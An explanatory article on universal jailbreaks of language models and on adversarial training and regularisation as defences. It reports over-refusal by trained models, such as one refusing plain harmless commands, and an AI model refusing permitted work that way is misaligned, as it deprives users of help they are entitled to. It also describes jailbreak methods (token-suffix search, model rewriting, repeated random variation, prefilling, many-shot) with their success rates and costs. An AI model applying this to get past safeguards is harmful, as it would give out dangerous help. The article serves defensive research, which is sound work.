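# Adversarial training and regularisation as defences against universal jailbreaks of language models

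## What is a universal jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it does something its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. Developers defend against jailbreaks partly through training. Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs on which the model fails and trains it to behave well on them. Regularisation adds a term or constraint to training that limits how the model may change, or favours smoother and more consistent behaviour. Other defences operate outside the model, such as safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that process requests, answers or internal activations and block what they classify as harmful.

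*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker turns a request P, which the model would normally refuse, into another prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. A judge compares the answer with P because T(P) may look nothing like P.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer computes new lists of numbers, called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

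Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a user can only change a prompt by whole tokens. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so anyone with access to the network can change them by arbitrarily small amounts. Much of the research on defences depends on this difference.

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, which includes plenty of dangerous material. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To teach refusal, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they have people or other models compare answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes the effect as a rise in the odds of safe completions relative to unsafe ones. The dangerous knowledge usually stays in the network, and the model refuses because a refusal has become much more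 probable than an answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that raises the odds of an unsafe completion again.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The older meaning of "universal" comes from image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern, a vector v no larger than a set bound, such that a classifier's label for x + v would differ from its label for x on most natural images x. Their pattern for one network, VGG-F, changed the labels of 93.7% of images not used to compute it, although no pixel value moved by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. A pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed the labels that each of five other networks gave to more than half of the images.

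They explained this geometrically. For each image, they considered the shortest push that carries it over the classifier's decision boundary, and found that the pushes for different images lie largely in the same small set of directions. A random vector from that set fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images, against 10% for a random vector of the same size from the whole space. On this account, the weakness is in the network, and any one pattern is just a way to exploit it. Research in this area continues. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports on a team that uses tiny pixel changes to jailbreak models that process both images and text.

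Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, extended the idea to text, where the attacker has to swap whole tokens. They attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word to the start of the second sentence made one such model label 99.43% of the pairs where it does follow as contradictions. They also explained that universality makes an attack worse because one person with access to a model can do the search, and anyone can then copy the result and use it without access or skill.

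In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned one suffix, a string of tokens appended to a request, on 25 harmful requests to chatbots and then tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes tuned on open models also worked on closed ones. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes broke it, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Those models are now outdated, but jailbreaks still transfer between models. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, the guest discusses jailbreaks that attackers found on small open models and that transferred directly to frontier systems.

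The newer meaning concerns what the attacker gains. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The text may differ from one query to the next, and a program may write it. The definition is meant for cases such as a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak that works on one question in five is of little use to such a person, who needs help with nearly all of the many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

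A suffix can therefore be universal in the first sense and not in the second. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, whereas Sharma and colleagues ask whether the answers are nearly as good as those of a model without safeguards. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, so an answer can meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that scramble the request and the answer. They don't find this drop very reassuring, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

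Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides the range between a harmless slip and a universal jailbreak into three grades. The company published it when restoring a model that it had withdrawn that June under US export controls. The grades depend on the threshold at which the safety classifiers block a request. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin around the harmful ones.

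- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but only into the safety margin or, at worst, into ambiguous territory.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour and little else.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. It was judging its own product, and an industry-wide severity framework was still a draft at the time.

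### Kinds of attack

Xu and colleagues sort published attacks into seven families. Five broader kinds are enough to follow the research on defences.

| Kind of attack | How it works | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-guided token search | A program computes which token swaps would make a harmful answer more likely, and keeps the best | The model's internals, or those of a similar open model |
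| Rewriting by another model | A second model rewords the request, reads the reply and tries again | Queries to the target, plus a model to do the rewriting |
| Repeated random variation | A program makes many small random changes to the request until one works | Queries only, but many of them |
| Long or multi-turn conversation | The attacker builds up context, over several turns or in one very long prompt, until the model goes along | Queries only |
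| Human craft | A person invents a persona, a story or a framing | Queries only |

A white-box attack needs the model's weights and gradients, which measure how a small change in each number in the model's computation would alter the output. A black-box attack needs only the access that any customer has. Token search, model rewriting and random variation are search-based attacks, in which an automatic procedure tries many prompts and keeps those that work best.

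Most published attacks are black-box, and they can be cheap. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that a successful jailbreak took an average of 34 seconds and cost about $0.03 when a model rewrote the prompt, while gradient search needed specialised hardware and usually far more time. The price has since risen for some targets. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

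Handwritten jailbreaks are the oldest kind. Xu and colleagues note that they tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Defenders still have to check for those patterns. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. It depends heavily on the number of tries allowed and the judge used, so both must be stated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests answered, not successful attempts. An attacker who succeeds on the 50th try scores the same on that request as one who succeeds on the first.

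The judge is usually another model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail on 50% of requests, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed harms on the second, the measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%, making the second system look safer when the two are equally safe.

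A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence should also be judged by its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but Cunningham and colleagues, who brought the rate down to 0.05%, wrote that the earlier figure had limited the system's use in practice.

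The number of tries can affect an attack's measured success rate more than anything else. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 tries and about 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had sampled that many answers per request. That study reported 89% success and compared it with 31% for gradient search, which had been allowed one answer.

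They also tested repeated requests without any jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, fifty times each at a high temperature, and got at least one answer that the judge rated harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a previous study had reached 88% on the same model, under a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so neither figure is a good measure of danger. The small gap between them still weakens the case that sophisticated attacks work much better than asking repeatedly.

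Independence rarely holds exactly, and even where it does, a single p rarely describes a whole test set. If half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is 1%, as before, but a hundred tries break only about 43% of the requests, and no number of tries will break more than half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in real data. For any single request, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly as a power law (−log of the success rate ≈ a·k^(−b), for constants a and b), because a few requests were very resistant. Biroli's measurements on five small open models, with up to 10,000 variations per request, suggest that even the power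 law is only approximate and that its exponent changes as the number of tries grows. Most of that work added noise directly to the embeddings, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

The tries may also not be independent. If the prompt is fixed and the model picks its tokens without randomness, the hundredth try repeats the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) requires some randomness, either in how the attacker encodes the request or in the target and its defences, before a many-tries figure can be interpreted. Variations also differ in quality. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the study that introduced repeated random variation, text prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time. Much of their success was luck, so the procedure is universal rather than any text it produces. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, since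 later tries have better odds than earlier ones.

### The weakness and the known ways of using it

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend the image classifier VGG-F against universal patterns by training it on them. They computed ten patterns, added them to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes. A new pattern computed against the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

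The experiment raises a question that applies to every attempt to train jailbreaks away, even though language models are not image classifiers and the methods have advanced a long way since. Can training remove the weakness, or only the known ways of exploiting it? Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, which leaves open how much training can do short of that. A model that has only learned to recognise old attacks will do well against those and badly against new ones. If training has removed the weakness itself, the model should also resist attacks that nobody had thought of when the training ended.

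## How does adversarial training work on a language model?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their classifier on patterns computed beforehand. Standard adversarial training is more demanding, because the trainer computes a new attack on the current network before each update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a single optimisation problem for image classifiers, and other researchers have since adapted it to language models.

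### The min-max objective

The trainer tries to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The inner search is an attack that finds, for each input, the allowed change that makes the network do worst. The outer update, which is the defence, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on those worst cases.

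If the inner maximum is small for some input, no change in S can fool the network on that input. This guarantee depends on the search finding the worst change or something close to it. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that it does for images. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into S whenever it leaves. For each of several test images, they started the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it. Under the strongest attacks in the study, networks trained this way kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

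Suppose a developer has three rewrites of one harmful request, and the model complies with them with probability 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60. Average-case training targets the mean, 0.24, which it can lower by reducing any of the three probabilities. Worst-case training targets the 0.60, because an attacker who knows all three rewrites will use that one. A model that complied with probability 0.24 on every rewrite would have the same average, but this attacker would be less than half as likely to succeed.

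Suppose training brings the 0.60 down to 0.05. The mean falls to about 0.06, and the rewrite at 0.10 becomes the worst case, so the next round has to target it. Neither the mean nor the worst case includes a fourth rewrite that nobody has found.

### Why text is harder than images

Unlike a pixel, which can change by a tiny amount, a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Gradients therefore only indicate which token swaps look promising, and the attacker has to try them out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

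Zou and colleagues found their suffixes with a search of this kind, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per attack prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Running the full search before every training update would therefore be very slow.

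Mazeika and colleagues also point out that jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of S. An attacker who perturbs an image must leave it looking the same, but someone writing a jailbreak can type anything. So while adversarial training on images smooths the network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood around each input, on a language model it has to rule out certain outputs whatever the input. The guarantee no longer holds in practice either, because a low loss on the prompts the search found is only weak evidence of a low loss on those it missed.

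### R2D2, step by step

Earlier researchers had tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues proposed a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, which keeps attacking the model as it changes but never starts the search from scratch. It maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each prompt comes with a target, which is the opening of an answer that complies with the harmful request. Training then repeats these steps 500 times:

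1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model, to make its target more probable. Put the improved prompts back in the pool.
3. Compute three losses and update the model's weights to reduce their sum.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied.

Five steps of GCG make a weak attack, but the progress on each prompt carries over to the next time it is drawn. The R2D2 run made 4,000 draws from its pool, so each place in the pool came up about 22 times. Running 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take over 1,300 hours on one A100. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

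The three losses have different jobs. Write p(t | x) for the probability that the model answers attack prompt x with target t.

- The away loss, −log(1 − p(t | x)), pushes the model away from the harmful opening.
- The toward loss, −log p(r | x), pulls it towards a fixed refusal, r.
- The utility loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a retain set, a collection of harmless examples that keeps the model useful. R2D2 used conversations from a public dataset, UltraChat.

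The away loss is about 0.92 when the target's probability is 0.60, 0.11 when it is 0.10, and 0.02 when it is 0.02. It therefore mainly affects training on the most successful prompts and has almost no effect once the target is unlikely. A model trained with this loss alone could still comply in different words, which is a good reason to add the toward loss. A model could minimise both losses by refusing everything, and the utility loss counteracts that.

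Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the whole method as one formula:

min over θ of { −E[ log p(r | x\*) + log(1 − p(t | x\*)) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ] }

The first average runs over harmful requests, and x\* is the attack prompt that makes t most probable. The second runs over the retain set, where x is an ordinary prompt and y a good answer to it. This objective has the same form as the one for images. But while Mądry's attacker maximises exactly the loss that the trainer minimises, the attacker here maximises the probability of one particular opening, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer. Even a perfect search for x\* could therefore miss a prompt that leads to a harmful answer with a different opening.

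Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from the same base without training it to avoid harm. They generated one answer per attack prompt, without randomness, and used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to judge it. GCG's attack success rate was 69.5% on Zephyr and under 6% on the R2D2 model. It was about 30% on Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most resistant model.

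GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model on plain harmful requests, but it succeeded 21% of the time on requests that came with a passage of background text. The improvement was also smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG.

The R2D2 model seemed moderately less useful than Mistral's own chat version, scoring 6.0 against 6.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. MT-Bench isn't designed to measure over-refusal, so we can't tell from these scores how many harmless requests the model refused.

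These are results on small models from early 2024. Much of the later research has kept the losses but changes the embeddings instead of searching over tokens. Fu and Wang explain that gradient methods can find these embedding changes far more quickly.

### One attack prompt for many requests

R2D2 saves computation by spreading each search over many updates. A trainer can also spread a search over many requests by looking for one suffix that works on all of them. But a shared suffix can never do better on a given request than the best suffix made for that request, so training only on shared suffixes means training against a weaker attacker.

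Liu, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Adversarial Tuning*, get around this by using the shared suffix as a starting point. They cluster harmful requests by similarity, pick the few farthest from each cluster's centre so that the sample is varied, and search for one suffix that works across the sample. A judge model tests the suffix on other requests, and the search keeps a batch of token swaps only if the success rate goes up. Finally, they adapt the shared suffix to each request in the cluster. Generating an attack prompt this way took about 20 search iterations, compared with 313 for ordinary GCG and 92 for GCG's universal version.

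The rest of their method is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than R2D2 is. They attack the original model, pair the attack prompts with safe replies written by GPT-4, and fine-tune on the pairs. Then they attack the fine-tuned model, this time using a second model to rewrite the requests in natural language, and fine-tune again. This trains the model on two large batches of attacks, whereas R2D2 changes the attacks slightly at every update.

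On Vicuna-13B, the average success rate of five attacks fell from about 51% to zero, as judged by a GPT model. On a dataset of requests not used in training, it fell from 52.2% to 0.2%. This second test used new requests but the same five attacks, although Liu and colleagues call it a test of "unknown" jailbreaks. Two of the attacks rewrite requests with a second model, much as the second stage of training does.

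The measured success rate also depended on the judge. Without any defence, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B was 92% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 15% when the GPT judge scored the answers.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven other open models on the prompts they had found by attacking Llama-2-7B. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, fell on all seven, and on Qwen1.5-7B it fell from 90% to zero. A developer could therefore run the search once and reuse the prompts on other models, at least for weaknesses that several models share.

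*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) describes a variant that does not change the model's weights. The trainer alternates between updating an attack prompt and a defence prompt, each against the other. The developer then places the finished defence prompt, a short piece of text, before every user's message. This adds very little computation when the model runs, and the paper reports that the prompt also protects models other than the one used to find it.

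### How long must the training attacks be?

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a defender can train on much shorter suffixes than attackers will use, because the training length needs to grow only as the square root of the attack length. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the defender only has to double the length used in training.

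Fu and colleagues prove this for a much simpler system than a chatbot, a transformer with a single layer and linear attention. Its prompt holds N worked examples of a linear rule, each a list of d numbers with its answer, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. The attacker adds M further examples at the end and may shift each of them by a limited distance. Each shifted example represents one suffix token, and the distance limit represents the limited vocabulary. The worst-case loss is hard to compute exactly, so they train the model to minimise an upper bound on it.

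The resulting bound on the model's error under attack is

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. The notation O( ) gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors. Only the last term involves the suffix lengths, and it stays the same as long as M_train grows in step with √M_test.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the true error may follow a different pattern. The bound doesn't get worse as attacks grow, but the error may still be large. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't be used to show that, say, training on 11-token attacks is enough to defend against 120-token ones.

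Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests and a model as judge. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including 120-token attacks. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

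Across all combinations of lengths, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio √M_test / M_train, with a correlation above 0.7 on every model. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for the square root specifically, since many other formulas that rise with the attack's length and fall with the training length would also correlate with success. The correlation was inconsistent for four other suffix attacks. For two of them, this doesn't count against the theorem, because training had already brought their success rates close to zero on most models. For the other two, Fu and colleagues suspect that training on a single kind of attack doesn't generalise well to other kinds.

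Training on longer suffixes didn't help against every kind of attack. When a second model rewrote the requests, the attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. All the models also lost some quality on ordinary tasks.

### Does it get easier with larger models?

Mądry and colleagues found that image networks needed considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, but size alone doesn't seem to make a language model robust. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family, although robustness differed a great deal between families.

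In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of adversarial training on models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, they turned the models into classifiers that, for example, label an email as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a suffix to flip the label. Using classification made it easy to define a successful attack and let them include very small models. In each round of training, they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples.

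On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation, both per round and in total.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute the defender and the attacker used. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on a single email succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used about ten times as much compute as the attack on one email, but it protects against attacks on every email.

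For each model, they also plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. Every slope was below 1, which means that when the defender doubled the compute used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. If the slope were 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

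The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, with the attacker needing more compute to overcome the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute than defending them. More efficient ways of finding attacks to train on would help the defender further. Universal attacks could help the attacker, because the study counted the compute for a separate attack on each input, whereas a universal attack can be found in one search and reused.

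*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak chat versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more compute to attack, but their resistance didn't necessarily increase by as much. Some of the extra compute goes to running a bigger model at every step of the search, which is a modest obstacle to an attacker with a large budget.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) presents a preregistered reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' public data on the Pythia classifiers. The adversarial training compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining compute for these models grows in proportion to size, so adversarial training accounts for a smaller share of total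 compute in larger models.

Extending this line to frontier models would be risky, because the data come from classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters and the training recipe varied with size. Canale also proves that if the true curve is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast it grows for large ones, because the fastest-growing term dominates only at larger sizes.

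## Can perturbing a model's internal values replace searching for attack prompts?

R2D2 uses nearly all of its computation to search for token swaps. Several later methods avoid that search by letting the attacker change numbers inside the network during training, either the prompt's embeddings or the activations in later layers. The model then learns to refuse despite the changes. Users can't make such changes by typing, so these methods are useful only if the protection carries over to real prompts.

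### Why the search becomes cheap

A forward pass runs a network once on an input. A backward pass then computes the gradient, and takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many numbers the attacker may change.

Suppose an attacker can change two numbers, and the loss is linear with gradient (3, 4). A change of (a, b) then raises the loss by 3a + 4b. If the change can have length at most 1, the worst one points along the gradient. The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the worst change is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the loss by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing only the second number would raise it by at most 4. With any number of dimensions, the worst change of length ε is ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, so a single backward pass is enough to find it.

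An attacker who swaps tokens can't take this step, because there is almost certainly no token at (0.6, 0.8). The nearest one might be at (−1, 2), more than twice as far away. The gradient predicts a rise of 5 there too, but the prediction gets less reliable with distance because real losses curve, so GCG has to test its candidate swaps. An attacker who can change the vectors directly can instead use projected gradient descent, which handles the curvature by taking repeated small steps.

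### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this to embeddings. Their attacker adds a vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt. No vector may be longer than ε, which they set at 5 to 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. The attacker takes ten gradient steps to find δ\*, the set of changes that makes a harmful opening t most probable. The trainer then updates the weights to minimise

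−E[ log p(r | e(x) + δ\*) − log p(t | e(x) + δ\*) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ]

where e(x) is the embedded prompt and r is a refusal. The second average runs over the retain set, without any attack.

These are R2D2's toward, away and utility losses, except that the away loss is log p(t) instead of −log(1 − p(t)). Lowering p(t) from 0.02 to 0.002 reduces R2D2's version by only 0.02, but it reduces log p(t) by 2.3, as any tenfold drop does. Because log p(t) has no lower limit, Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to keep training from pushing either adversarial loss too far. When they tried R2D2's away loss instead, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

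By their count, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to compute one attack, while the continuous method needs 10 of each. Over a whole training run, they count at least 299 times as many passes for R2D2. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several of these defences, estimates that training Zephyr 7B costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with continuous adversarial training.

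Fine-tuning Gemma, a small model from Google, on the same data without any attack gave no extra robustness, so the gains come from the perturbations. With one attack step instead of ten, robustness was similar but the model was slightly less useful.

It is less clear which method gives the more robust model. Xhonneux and colleagues tested both versions of Zephyr with PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request after reading each reply. It succeeded on 10% of 40 requests after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. *MixAT* reports nearly the reverse for the released models, also on 40 requests: 42.5% after continuous training and 7.5% after R2D2. PAIR involves a lot of chance, and each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, but neither seems enough to explain such a large reversal, so the two teams' set-ups probably differed in some way that affected the results.

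The comparison of over-refusal is clearer. Continuous training causes less of it than R2D2, but still a substantial amount. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when given a plain command but agreed when asked politely, and that it also agreed to some harmful requests when they were polite. Harmful training requests are mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands as such. To test for this, they wrote 40 harmless commands in the same style. In *MixAT*'s tests, the R2D2 model answered 30% of these and the continuously trained model 97.5%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, the R2D2 model answered 34% and the continuously trained model 51%, compared with 99% for the original Zephyr.

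Fu and Wang have since tested continuous training on six open models, with five tries per attack prompt. GCG's average success rate fell from 85% to 13% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 21% on Qwen2.5-7B. The loss of usefulness varied widely between models. When a judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Qwen's win rate fell from 91% to 77% and Mistral-7B's from 91% to 16%.

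### Why protection might carry over to real prompts

When a model is trained to refuse everywhere within distance ε of a prompt in embedding space, that region probably contains no other real prompts, because swapping even one token moves the prompt too far. If two tokens' embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.4 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used. A jailbreak suffix also adds tokens, while the training attacker only alters existing ones. The protection must therefore extend well beyond the region covered in training.

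There is some evidence that perturbing internal values can replace searching for attack prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues compared Gemma models trained with different settings and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, which searches for attack prompts. They compared only a few models, all with the same base and training method, so the correlation may be weaker for other models or methods.

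Fu and Wang prove that protection carries over in a much simpler system. They take the kind of one-layer linear transformer used in the proof about suffix lengths, with its N worked examples, and add a matrix W that turns each example into an embedding. During training, the attacker may shift every example's embedding by up to ε. Afterwards, a different attacker shifts the last M examples themselves, before the embedding step, by up to ρ. As in the earlier proof, training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Fu and Wang solve for the resulting model. Its error under the second attack is at most

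O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. If σ_min is 1 and the other quantities stay fixed, doubling ε from 1 to 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 17 and cuts the first term by almost 90%. Fu and Wang also use the bound to derive a regularisation penalty on uneven singular values.

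But the other quantities needn't stay fixed, because W is learned in training and may change with ε. According to the formula for the trained model, its predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is impossible to manipulate but useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything. Its error is a constant that fits within the bound's O(1) term, so the bound can improve while the model gets worse at its job. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Gemma, where a larger radius made the model more robust but less useful.

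The theorem shows that training on shifted embeddings can protect against shifted inputs in at least one system. But a chatbot has many non-linear layers, its users can't shift tokens by small amounts, and a harmful answer is very different from a regression error. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to work out which radius would protect a full model, or which jailbreaks it would protect against.

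### Attacking the inner layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to activations deeper in the network. Later layers represent more abstract features of a text, so a change there might imitate the effect of many different prompts. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* describes an early, untargeted version, in which the attacker only pushed the model away from good behaviour.

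Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. For each harmful request x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

−log p(t | x, δ) − log(1 − p(r | x, δ))

where t is now a full harmful answer and r a harmless one. This makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. The trainer then minimises the same expression with t and r swapped, plus a loss on ordinary requests without any perturbation. The attacker changes the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it does so at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

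Sheshadri and colleagues combined these latent attacks with embedding attacks. They measured success with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader based on GPT-4o. Besides direct requests, they used PAIR, GCG, an older token search called AutoPrompt, prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the model's answer) and many-shot prompts (long prompts full of examples of compliance) combined with GCG. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

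| Measure | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge test) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
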